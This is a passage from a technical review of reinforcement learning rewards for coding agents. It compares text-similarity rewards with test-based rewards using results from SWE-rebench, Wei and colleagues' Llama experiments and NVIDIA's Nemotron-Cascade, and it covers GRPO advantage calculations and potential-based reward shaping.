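| *SWE-Universe* (2026) | 807,693 | 52,960 projects |

*SWE-Universe* includes 717,122 tasks from pull requests with a linked issue and 90,571 from pull requests without one, which use the pull request's title and description as the problem statement. Wei and colleagues used at most 51,200 problems, so a lab with either set could now repeat a run as long as theirs with a test reward and never show the model the same task twice.

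Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 further tasks, which reuse the installation recipes from SWE-rebench V2. A language model wrote the problem descriptions from the pull request and the developers' patch, so the descriptions may give away the answer. In a check of 509 descriptions produced this way, 23 percent leaked some detail of the implementation and 2.4 percent leaked the solution outright.

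A task that runs isn't necessarily worth training on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a prompt so vague that an agent can hardly solve the task in the way the tests expect. *SWE-Universe* reports that its own data included ambiguous descriptions and tests that didn't match the descriptions. The agent it built to judge task quality agreed with human labels only 78.7 percent of the time.

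Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to flag tasks with problems, such as a test that requires a function name missing from the issue. In a sample, the model GLM-4.7 solved 34 percent of the clean tasks and 6 percent of the flagged ones within three attempts. When every rollout on a task fails, GRPO gets no training signal from it, but the trainers still pay for the containers. Badertdinov and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on the collection, so their results don't show how much the flagged tasks hurt a trained model.

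SWE-rebench V2 covers only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes many systems that need a separate database or several services running together. A similarity reward can still use fixes from those projects.

### Time and hardware

The environments only have to be built once. SWE-rebench V2 required 583,809 Docker builds averaging 2.71 minutes each, or about 26,400 hours of computing. Most builds didn't produce a usable task, so this works out to about 49 minutes for each task in the final collection. Using a language model to work out the installations cost only about $1,900 at commercial prices. The finished images take up 26.36 tebibytes, a little under one gigabyte per task.

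Test runs, on the other hand, take time at every rollout. Xu and colleagues ran the tests for the developers' own patches in SWE-bench Verified on a 64-core server and measured an average of 50 seconds per task. At that speed, scoring the roughly 819,000 rollouts in Wei and colleagues' run would have taken about 11,400 hours. Tests can take much longer on models' patches than on developers' patches, because some models' patches contain infinite loops. When Xu and colleagues trained their own agent, 29 of 49 validation tasks hit the 30-minute limit.

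Running many containers at once shortens the wait but makes the system harder to keep running. Together AI needed 512 containers at each training step, for 64 problems with eight rollouts each. Running several experiments at once required thousands of containers, and Docker's central process crashed. The team moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines. Each machine had about 200 processor cores and over 6 terabytes of fast storage. *VerlTool*, which uses environments from the same source, gives each task one or two processor cores and 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, 512 containers need 512 to 1,024 cores and up to 2 terabytes of memory, in addition to the graphics processors that run the model. DeepSWE used 64 Nvidia H100 graphics processors for six days. *VerlTool* reports that the main bottleneck was reading and writing to disk as the containers started.

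Running containers in parallel doesn't shorten the slowest test run. If the trainer waits for all 512 rewards before it updates the model, one patch with an infinite loop holds up the whole step until the time limit. Over 200 steps, when Together AI reports its main gain, a 30-minute limit could add 100 hours of waiting, most of a six-day run. The five-minute limit caps the delay at about 17 hours. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that container setup and testing took little time on average but far longer in a few cases. Some systems, including the one in *SWE-Universe*, train asynchronously, so the model can keep learning while slow rollouts finish.

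The agent's own work took up most of the time in *LEGO-RL*, which limits how much a lab could save by changing the reward. Switching from tests to similarity would remove the test run at the end and allow tasks that have no tests, but an agent that opens files and runs commands would still need a container for the whole rollout. *SWE-World* (2026) makes this point about an earlier system that replaced some of its test runs with a model's judgement and still needed Docker during the rollouts. *SWE-World* instead uses language models to simulate the command results and the test runs, while *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) offers a way to train without containers.

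Wei and colleagues avoided the containers because their model replies once with a set of edits and runs no commands during training. That design therefore contributed as much to the low cost of their run as the similarity reward did. A lab that kept the design but scored the edits with tests would need a container only for the minute or so that an average test run takes.

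## When does partial credit help a model learn, and when does it mislead?

The main argument for partial credit is that a model learns nothing when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, which happens often when tasks are hard and the reward is binary. Running the tests takes as much compute in these cases as when the model does learn. Similarity scores nearly always differ between rollouts, so they give the model a signal, but that signal may steer it away from a working fix.

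### When every rollout gets the same score

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of passing the tests on a task and makes *G* independent attempts. They all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all pass with probability $p^G$, so the chance that the group teaches nothing is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^G + p^G$$

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), which covers training models to write small programs for graphics processors, derives this formula and applies it to a success rate of 6 percent with eight rollouts. In that case, the trainers would waste 61 percent of the groups. The table shows the results for other success rates and group sizes.

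| Success rate on the task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 92% | 73% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

Training wastes as many groups at a 98 percent success rate as at 2 percent, but the waste matters more on hard tasks, because the model has little left to learn from tasks it nearly always solves. The exact-match reward that Wei and colleagues tried is an extreme case of this waste, because a model hardly ever reproduces a developer's patch character for character.

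The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average success rate can greatly underestimate how many groups are wasted. If a model solves every task 30 percent of the time, groups of 16 attempts almost always contain both successes and failures. If it solves half the tasks 60 percent of the time and never solves the other half, the average is still 30 percent, but it learns nothing from half the groups.

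*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance during training and the share of problems on which all its rollouts fail. This doesn't prove that such problems hold the model back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a correct rollout under a binary reward is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, so a rare success gets a lot of weight. If that rollout passed only because the tests missed a mistake, the mistake gets the same weight.

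### Small differences at full weight

Suppose four patches all fail the tests and have similarities of 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48. The test reward gives each an advantage of zero. The similarities have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so the similarity reward gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

GRPO would give similarities of 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 exactly the same advantages as 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The differences in the first group are probably meaningful. The patch at 0.05 may have edited the wrong file, while the one at 0.95 nearly reproduces the developers' change. But the gap between 0.42 and 0.48 could come from the wording of a comment, and it would affect training just as strongly.

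*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, shows that if all the rewards in a group are equal except one that is slightly higher, that rollout gets the same advantage as a full success among failures. When the differences are no bigger than the error in measuring the reward, the error can determine which rollouts training reinforces. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that training updates become noisier as the variance of a task's rewards shrinks.

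For a trainer who wants working patches, differences in comments, variable names or function order act much like noise in a similarity score, even though the same two texts always get the same score.

Leaving out the division reduces this problem. The four advantages become −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, so the group has almost no effect on training, while the widely spread group keeps advantages of up to 0.45. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noiseless. Wei and colleagues normalized the rewards within each group, so small differences in similarity could have counted as much as large ones in their run.

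A trainer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many tasks. If that standard deviation is 0.2, advantages range from −0.15 to +0.15 in the closely spaced group and from −2.25 to +2.25 in the widely spread one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group's weight then depends on its share of the variance in rewards.

### A correct patch below the average

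Changing the scale can't help if the similarity score ranks the patches in the wrong order. In the following group, only patch C fixes the bug.

| Patch | Passes the tests | Similarity | Advantage from similarity | Advantage from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.90 | +1.10 | −0.58 |
| B | no | 0.85 | +0.73 | −0.58 |
| C | yes | 0.70 | −0.37 | +1.73 |
| D | no | 0.55 | −1.46 | −0.58 |

As with the Django patches, training on similarity favours broken patches over the working one. Without the division, C's advantage would be −0.05, so training would still wrongly push the model away from C, but less strongly.

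C's advantage also depends on the other patches it is compared with. If the other three had similarities of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46, the mean would be about 0.51 and C's advantage would be +1.72, almost the same as from the tests. A correct but unusual patch therefore gets a high advantage when the other attempts edit the wrong place, but a low one when they are near-copies of the developers' fix that don't work. Near-copies should become more common as the model learns to imitate developers, so a similarity reward may help more early in training than later.

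### Experiments with partial credit

Partial credit had already produced a disappointing result in 2015. Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, trained small neural networks to copy strings, add numbers and carry out similar procedures. The network moved a read head over the input and wrote one symbol at a time. They compared three rewards for each symbol:

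- the 0/1 reward gave 1 for a correct symbol and 0 otherwise;
- the discretized reward gave 1, 1/2 or 1/3 if the correct symbol was the network's first, second or third choice;
- the continuous reward was the probability that the network assigned to the correct symbol.

The table gives the median training time in minutes.

| Task | 0/1 | Discretized | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
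| Reversing | 3.1 | 3.1 | 59.7 |
| Following arrows | 11.1 | 9.5 | 250.0 |
| Adding two numbers | 21.1 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Adding three numbers | 81.9 | 77.9 | 131.9 |
| Multiplying by one digit | 24.7 | 26.5 | 26.6 |

The continuous reward was slowest on every task, while the discretized reward took about as long as the 0/1 reward. Zaremba and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the continuous reward made the problem less stable. That reward depended on the network's own probabilities, so the reward for the same correct symbol changed during training. A similarity reward doesn't have this problem, because a given patch always gets the same score. The experiment shows that a finer-grained reward doesn't always speed up learning, but it is weak evidence about text similarity.

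They also varied how often the network could earn a reward by luck, by changing the base in which it added numbers. Training took 250 minutes in base 2, where half of all random guesses were right, and 21.1 minutes in base 10, where lucky guesses were much rarer. They concluded that a rare but reliable reward is better than a frequent but noisy one. But changing the base also changes the addition table the network has to learn, and the times for the bases in between don't follow a smooth trend.

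In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by training models on self-contained programming problems with either the usual binary test reward or the fraction of tests passed. Both rewards come from running the same tests, so the comparison isolates the effect of partial credit. They trained for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and tested the models on 403 other problems. One run used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

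The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16.

| Starting model and method | Binary, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Binary, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
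| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, three of the four differences are 0.3 points or less, which is about one problem. With 16 attempts, the pass-rate models are behind by about two points in every comparison. In the first row's run, the pass-rate model improved faster early on but did not stay ahead. The early gain was smaller with RLOO, and Li and colleagues think GRPO's division may have amplified the partial scores while full successes were rare.

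The pass rate did provide the extra signal its supporters want. In the groups where rewards differed, 47.2 percent of rollouts had a score strictly between 0 and 1. But this hardly changed which training problems the model could solve. Of the 3,521 training problems, the two models in the first row both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Only one model solved each of the remaining 97, and these were split almost evenly between the two.

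To find out why, Li and colleagues collected 392 problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed. For each problem, they applied a single pass-rate update and measured whether a known correct solution became more probable. On the whole, its probability barely changed. When they added a differently worded correct solution to the group of rollouts, the same kind of update made the known solution clearly more probable.

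DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then sorted the failed attempts into those that needed a small repair and those that took the wrong approach. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4 percent), at least one attempt with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while one that needed a small repair had a negative advantage. In one example, a program that divided huge integers passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. An attempt with a better method but a logical error passed fewer tests and got a lower reward.

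The 57.4 percent figure depends on DeepSeek-R1's judgement. It compared each attempt with one correct solution, and attempts that used a different core algorithm counted as on the wrong track. Some of those may have been repairable, just as a patch can be right without resembling the developers'. The training results in the table don't depend on these labels, so they are stronger evidence. *Beyond Binary* (2026), however, argues that partial credit from tests can be reliable and that binary rewards are too sparse.

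Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where partial credit was essential. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a new programming syntax for the game, so the model could not have seen solutions before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

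Training on the binary reward alone made no progress, as the formula predicts. Training on the pass rate alone stalled after about 100 steps, with under 0.01 percent of rollouts passing every test. Sun and colleagues then used the pass rate as a warm-up before switching to the binary reward. For about 450 steps the model still passed all tests less than 1 percent of the time, but then it improved suddenly and eventually solved nearly every puzzle.

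Li and colleagues also tried using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the rest. The model reached 40.6 percent with one attempt, the same as with the binary reward alone. The two studies' results probably differ because of the problems they used. Sun and colleagues' puzzles have a common solution strategy, so one lucky success could help with all of them, whereas Li and colleagues used a mixture of problems and models that could already solve many of them. Partial credit helped at the start of training in both studies, but the benefit lasted only for Sun and colleagues' model, which had no successes to learn from.

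When the task is to edit existing code, the pass rate can also reward a model for changing nothing. If a project has 99 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, a no-op patch earns 0.99. An attempted fix that breaks two old tests without passing the new one earns 0.97, so training would favour the no-op patch. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests avoids this, but there are often very few of them, so the score becomes almost binary again.

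### Adding a reward without changing the goal

Sun and colleagues removed the partial credit before it could distort the final result. Reward-shaping theory describes a way to keep an extra reward throughout training without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied agents that move through a series of states and collect rewards along the way. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* has the form

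$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential Φ gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less unless it equals 1. Unless the designer knows more about the problem, any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based reward would subtract as much for riding away as it adds for riding back, so a full circle would add up to zero.

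The same method could work for an agent that edits code in several steps. The potential would be the similarity between its current patch and the reference patch, with γ = 1. If three edits raise the similarity from 0 to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.9, the agent receives extra rewards of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2. When it submits the patch, it receives −0.9, so the extra rewards add up to zero.

The partial credit must be subtracted at the end because the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the attempt is over. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that leftover potential would bias the total and could change the best policy. A similarity score that is added at the end and never subtracted is leftover potential, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

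With the repayment, the extra reward has no effect on GRPO in its usual form. GRPO scores each rollout as a whole, and the extra rewards add up to the same total for every rollout on a task, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This kind of shaping helps only if the training method uses the timing of rewards within a rollout. If a trainer instead gives GRPO a single similarity score at the end, that score may change the goal.

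A similarity bonus could mislead a model by rewarding imitation more than working fixes. Suppose a model can approach a task in two ways. If it designs its own fix, it passes the tests 50 percent of the time with an average similarity of 0.2. If it imitates the developers' usual style, it passes 40 percent of the time with an average similarity of 0.9. With a test reward alone, designing its own fix earns a higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.4. If the trainer adds the full similarity score, imitation earns more, 1.3 against 0.7, although it fixes fewer bugs. If the trainer adds only a tenth of the similarity score, designing its own fix again earns more, 0.52 against 0.49. A small bonus can therefore be harmless, but how small it must be depends on the task.

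Wei and colleagues used similarity as the whole reward for correctly formatted patches, not just as a bonus. The developers' own patch still gets the highest score, and it normally fixes the bug. A model that could always reproduce that patch would do well on either a similarity reward or a test reward. Real models can't always reproduce it, so they learn whatever raises their average similarity, which may or may not include fixing the bug.

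### Remedies that keep the reward binary

Trainers can also get more signal from hard tasks without giving partial credit, for example by using larger groups of rollouts, but these take a lot of time to run. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time, it needs 114 rollouts to bring the chance that they all fail below 10 percent. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 50 seconds per test run, so scoring those rollouts would take 95 minutes of test time for a single task. If the model can't solve the task at all, a larger group won't help.

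Filtering can reduce the number of rollouts wasted on tasks with no signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops every group in which all rewards are equal. This keeps those groups out of the update, but only after the trainer has generated their rollouts. Estimating each task's difficulty in advance avoids generating them, but the estimate can be wrong for the most useful tasks. If the trainer tries each task 16 times and discards those with no success, it will discard about 72 percent of tasks with a 2 percent success rate. The model might have learned to solve some of them later, so it makes sense to test the discarded tasks again as the model improves.

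Filtering out faulty tasks carries less of that risk. GLM-4.7 succeeded within three attempts on 6 percent of the tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues flagged. If those tasks were all equally hard, its success rate would be about 2 percent per attempt, so most groups of 16 attempts would produce no signal.

Another remedy, from *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), replaces GRPO's group average with a fixed reference, so a correct rollout always gets +1 and a wrong one always gets −1. When all rollouts fail, the model becomes less likely to repeat any of them. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one rollout in a group succeeds, provided the model has some chance of success to begin with. When that chance is tiny, most of the probability taken from the failed attempts goes to other wrong answers, so the update helps little.

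A stronger starting model reduces the waste on every task it solves more often. Raising the success rate from 2 to 10 percent cuts the share of empty groups of 16 from 72 to 19 percent. At a 2 percent success rate, the trainer would need groups of 84 to get the same result. Supervised training before reinforcement learning can produce a gain of this size. Wei and colleagues tested two versions of a model, giving each the files to edit and one attempt per task. The original fixed 5.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified and the version with supervised training fixed 29.6 percent, partly because the original rarely used the required answer format.

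A hard task can also be made easier at first. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this for reasoning problems by starting each rollout with part of a correct solution and having the model write the rest. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of the hard problems within 16 attempts, so many training problems gave no signal. A controller adjusts the length of the given part to keep the success rate near a target. The reward remains binary, the model gets no credit for the text it was given, and it has to solve the final evaluation problems from scratch.

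For code editing, a trainer could give the model the developers' changes to one file and ask it to write the rest of the fix. This would use the reference patch to help the model reach a working fix without penalizing it for finishing in its own way. The trainer would still need a fail-to-pass test, which most pull requests lack.

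## Does training on similarity produce models that fix more bugs?

A similarity reward needs no tests, so it would be useful even if models learned only part of what they can learn from tests. The best-known evidence that models learn something from it comes from Wei and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025). Their model fixed more than six times as many bugs after training as before, but most of that gain came from learning to write answers in the required format.

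### Llama before and after

Wei and colleagues started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta that already followed instructions. They trained one version with the similarity reward and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers and gets no reward. The supervised version needed more preparation, because the team had to generate examples with written-out reasoning and mix in general coding and dialogue data.

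Each model received the files that needed changing, so the test measured skill at writing fixes separately from skill at finding files. Each model had one attempt per task and always chose the most probable next token. The original Llama also had an easier trial in which it made 20 attempts per task, and a program discarded the malformed answers and took a majority vote among the rest.

| Model | Correct format | Tasks fixed | Fixed, out of correctly formatted |
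|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, one attempt | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Original Llama, vote over 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. The original Llama wrote a correctly formatted answer for only 61 of the 500 tasks, but it fixed 27 of those 61. That is 44 percent, a higher rate than either trained version's, probably because the tasks it formatted correctly were easier. It would not have fixed 44 percent of all 500. Still, the original model could clearly fix many more bugs than the 5.4 percent it fixed here. With 20 attempts and a vote, it fixed 83 tasks without any training.

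The supervised version is a better baseline because it had learned the format just as well. The similarity-trained model beat it by 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. The two versions were also trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the similarity reward alone.

### The exact-match run

Wei and colleagues then repeated the training, changing only the reward from similarity to exact matching. Both runs kept the penalty of −1 for a malformed answer.

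| Reward for a correctly formatted patch | Correct format | Tasks fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if identical to the reference patch, otherwise 0 | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Similarity to the reference patch, from 0 to 1 | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The average exact-match reward was still about zero when training ended, so the model hardly ever reproduced the developers' patch. Yet the share of tasks it fixed rose from 5.4 percent to 29.0 percent. The penalty for malformed answers explains most of this improvement. In a group with 15 well-formed but inexact patches and one malformed answer, GRPO gives the malformed answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. When all 16 are well formed and none is exact, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

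The exact-match run therefore roughly measures what format training alone achieves. It gained 23.6 points over the original Llama, and the similarity run gained 29.4. By that estimate, about 80 percent of the similarity run's improvement came from format training and about 20 percent, or 5.8 points, came from grading the patches. The split is approximate, because the exact-match model may have reproduced a few easy one-line fixes, and GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight.

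The paper also reports that the exact-match reward grew more slowly during training. This is weak evidence, because a patch's similarity score is never lower than its exact-match score, so the similarity curve would be higher even if both models wrote identical patches. The repair scores are the fair comparison, and they differ by 29 of 500 tasks, or 5.8 percentage points. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 2.9 points, half the observed difference. Both models were tested on the same tasks, which normally makes a comparison more precise. But the team trained only one model per reward, and a repeat of either run could score somewhat higher or lower.

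Wei and colleagues conclude that the graded reward captures partial correctness and gradual improvement. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because the two rewards differ both in how many values they take and in how often a patch receives any reward. A binary reward that gave 1 to any patch with a similarity above, say, 0.8 would also have rewarded patches far more often than exact matching did, and it might have closed some of the gap.

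The experiment doesn't show how well test rewards would work, and exact matching is a poor stand-in for them even though both are binary. The exact-match model almost never received a 1 in training, yet 29 percent of its patches on the benchmark passed the tests. A test reward would have given all of those passing patches a 1. If the training problems were about as hard as the benchmark's, and the successes were not concentrated on a few of them, most groups of 16 would have contained both passing and failing patches. Test rewards would then have largely avoided the shortage of signal that held back exact matching.

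### The 41.0 percent headline

The score that made the paper famous, 41.0 percent, comes from a much more elaborate procedure than one attempt with the right files. Wei and colleagues put the trained model into a pipeline called Agentless Mini, which works in four steps:

1. The model picks the files to edit from an outline of the project's folders and files.
2. It writes 500 candidate patches.
3. It writes 30 candidate tests meant to reproduce the reported problem.
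4. A program runs tests on the candidate patches and uses the results to choose one patch to submit.

Running code therefore contributed to the headline score, even though training never used it. The number of candidate patches mattered a good deal:

| Candidate patches per issue | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6% |
| 40 | 35.6% |
| 80 | 37.0% |
| 160 | 40.0% |
| 320 | 40.6% |
| 500 | 41.0% |

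Increasing the number of candidate patches from 20 to 500 added 7.4 points, more than the 5.8-point gap between the similarity reward and exact matching. Adding tests helped less. With 500 patches, the score rose from 38.8 percent with one generated test to 41.0 percent with 20, and ten more tests added nothing. The team lists the large amount of sampling as a limitation of the method, since it may be impractical for projects whose tests are expensive to run.

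It is hard to say how much of the 41.0 percent is due to the similarity reward, because the main results table has no row for the original Llama in the same pipeline. The table does include an early 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained extensively on raw pull requests, that reached 31.0 percent with Agentless Mini. The pipeline and the data can therefore bring a much smaller model to within 10 percentage points of the 41.0 percent result.

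The other models under 100 billion parameters in that table scored between 1.2 and 32.0 percent. They had different starting models and mostly different pipelines, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. But the strongest of them had learned partly from the outputs of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the similarity-trained Llama used only public data and no proprietary model. A lab could therefore reach a competitive score, by the standards of early 2025, without training on a stronger model's outputs.

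### Effects outside software engineering

The reinforcement learning used only GitHub issues, so Wei and colleagues checked whether it had damaged the model's other abilities. They gave all three versions tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge, with one attempt per question.

| Test | Original Llama | Supervised | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (writing short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
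| BigCodeBench-Hard, instruction version (using code libraries) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion version | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval (working out a program's input) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval (working out a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

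The similarity-trained model matched or beat the original on every test. Its largest gains were in predicting what programs do, a skill that bug fixing uses directly.

The gain in mathematics again comes mostly from answer format. Strict marking requires the model to put its final answer in a specified form. Under lenient marking, which drops that requirement, the gain shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8. The choice of marking also affects the paper's claim that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average. Across the five subject areas, supervised fine-tuning lowers the average score from 63.2 to 61.8 under strict marking but raises it from 64.7 to 65.4 under lenient marking. The similarity-trained model averages 68.5 under both, ahead of the other two versions.

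The team thinks these results suggest that reinforcement learning on real software data teaches general reasoning. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't include the exact-match version. A different reward might have produced similar gains, because the model would still have practiced reasoning through bugs at length.

### A 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested text similarity on a different family of models. The NVIDIA team built general-purpose models of 8 and 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 by training on one subject after another, with bug fixing last. Like Wei and colleagues, they wanted to avoid running large numbers of containers.

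For their comparison of rewards they took an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet had reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. It already fixed 41.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified when given the right files, so it had far less to learn about format than Llama did. Their reward gives:

- 1 for a patch identical to the developers';
- 0 for a no-op patch;
- −1 for a patch that a program can't parse;
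- a similarity score for anything else.

They computed that score in two ways. The first was text similarity, following Wei and colleagues. For the second, they asked a language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the two patches were equivalent in meaning, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. This method can in principle recognise a correct fix that is worded differently.

The judged score also depends indirectly on tests. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that its developers trained the judge with test results instead of text similarity to reduce shortcuts. The judge's scores may therefore reflect some of what it learned from those results, although nobody runs the patches it scores.

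The NVIDIA team also tried each score with any value below 0.5 set to 0. Every training run used 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. They evaluated each model four times in each of two settings, one with the right files given and one with four files retrieved by a separate search. The table gives the average resolve rate, with the share of tasks fixed in at least one of the four runs in brackets.

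| Reward | Right files given | Retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% (55.8%) | 38.8% (54.4%) |
| Text similarity | 42.6% (57.0%) | 41.2% (54.0%) |
| Text similarity, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.8% (58.0%) | 41.6% (55.2%) |
| Judged similarity | 43.0% (58.6%) | 42.3% (56.4%) |
| Judged similarity, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.9% (57.0%) | 42.1% (56.8%) |

Every trained model averages higher than the starting model, but text similarity added only 0.9 points with the right files. For Llama, text similarity had beaten exact matching by 5.8 points.

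### How much could chance explain?

Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, but the bracketed figures allow a rough estimate. Each score averages 2,000 attempts, four at each of 500 tasks, and the attempts vary because the model picks its words partly at random. If the model fixes a given task with probability *p*, the variance of a single attempt at it is *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the average is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks, divided by 2,000.

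The values of *p* are unknown, but the gap between the two figures in a cell limits them. For one task, the chance of at least one success in four attempts exceeds the chance of success in one by

$$1-(1-p)^4-p = p(1-p)\,(3-3p+p^2)$$

The last factor is always between 1 and 3, so the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is between a third of the gap and the whole gap. For the starting model with the right files, the gap is 14.1 points, so the mean is between 0.047 and 0.141. The other cells give similar values. The standard error of a difference between two models is then between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

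With the right files, the gain from text similarity was 0.9 points, about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With retrieved files, the gain was 2.4 points, between two and three and a half standard errors, so chance variation in the attempts is unlikely to explain it. Judged similarity beat text similarity by 0.4 and 1.1 points, too little to show that the judge is better.

This estimate leaves out random variation between training runs. Another experiment in the same paper gives an idea of its size. Four models trained with the judged reward differed only in maximum prompt length, which ranged from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. With the right files, they scored 44.0, 43.0, 44.1 and 42.8 percent in order of length. The scores show no steady trend, which suggests that much of the 1.3-point spread is noise. The difference between text similarity and judged similarity was less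 than a third of that spread.

The four runs strengthen the case for the judged reward itself, since all of them beat the starting model, by an average of 1.8 points with the right files and 3.2 with retrieved files. The gain from text similarity rests on two runs, one with the cut-off and one without, which agree with each other but are smaller.

### What the training taught

Training on similarity helped more with retrieved files than with the right files, perhaps because some training prompts included irrelevant files. Some prompts contained only the files that needed changing, while others contained up to five files in random order, including irrelevant ones. The starting model had seen only the right files in its supervised bug-fixing examples, and it scored 2.9 points lower with retrieved files than with the right ones. That gap fell to 1.4 points after training on text similarity and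 to 0.7 after training on judged similarity.

Much of the measured gain may therefore be skill at ignoring irrelevant files, which a test reward on the same prompts could teach too.

With retrieved files, training on text similarity raised the average fix rate by 2.4 points, but the share of tasks fixed at least once in four runs (the bracketed figures) fell from 54.4 to 54.0 percent. The model fixed roughly as many different tasks as before, and it fixed them more reliably.

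How Wang and colleagues selected training problems may also have limited what the model could learn. They kept a problem if fewer than four of eight sampled patches had a similarity above 0.5 and at least one of eight patches from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had a similarity above zero. This rule selects problems where the sampled patches look unlike the developers', including some a model may already solve in its own way. On those problems, the text reward pushes the model to change a working approach.

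For the released models, the team used judged similarity without the cut-off as the reward and doubled the rollouts per prompt to 16. This final stage raised the scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models from 33.3 to 38.5 percent and from 31.6 to 37.2 percent, and that of the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6 to 43.1 percent. The previous stage, reinforcement learning on programming problems with a test reward, had changed the same scores by no more than one point. Training on repair therefore helped more than training on self-contained programs, although longer prompts again contributed. As with Llama, using tests to select patches added a great deal. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 53.8 percent when a program chose among many candidate patches with the help of existing and generated tests.

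### The cut-off at 0.5

GRPO magnifies small differences between bad patches. The cut-off addresses this by giving every patch with a similarity below 0.5 a reward of 0, so the differences between those patches don't affect training.

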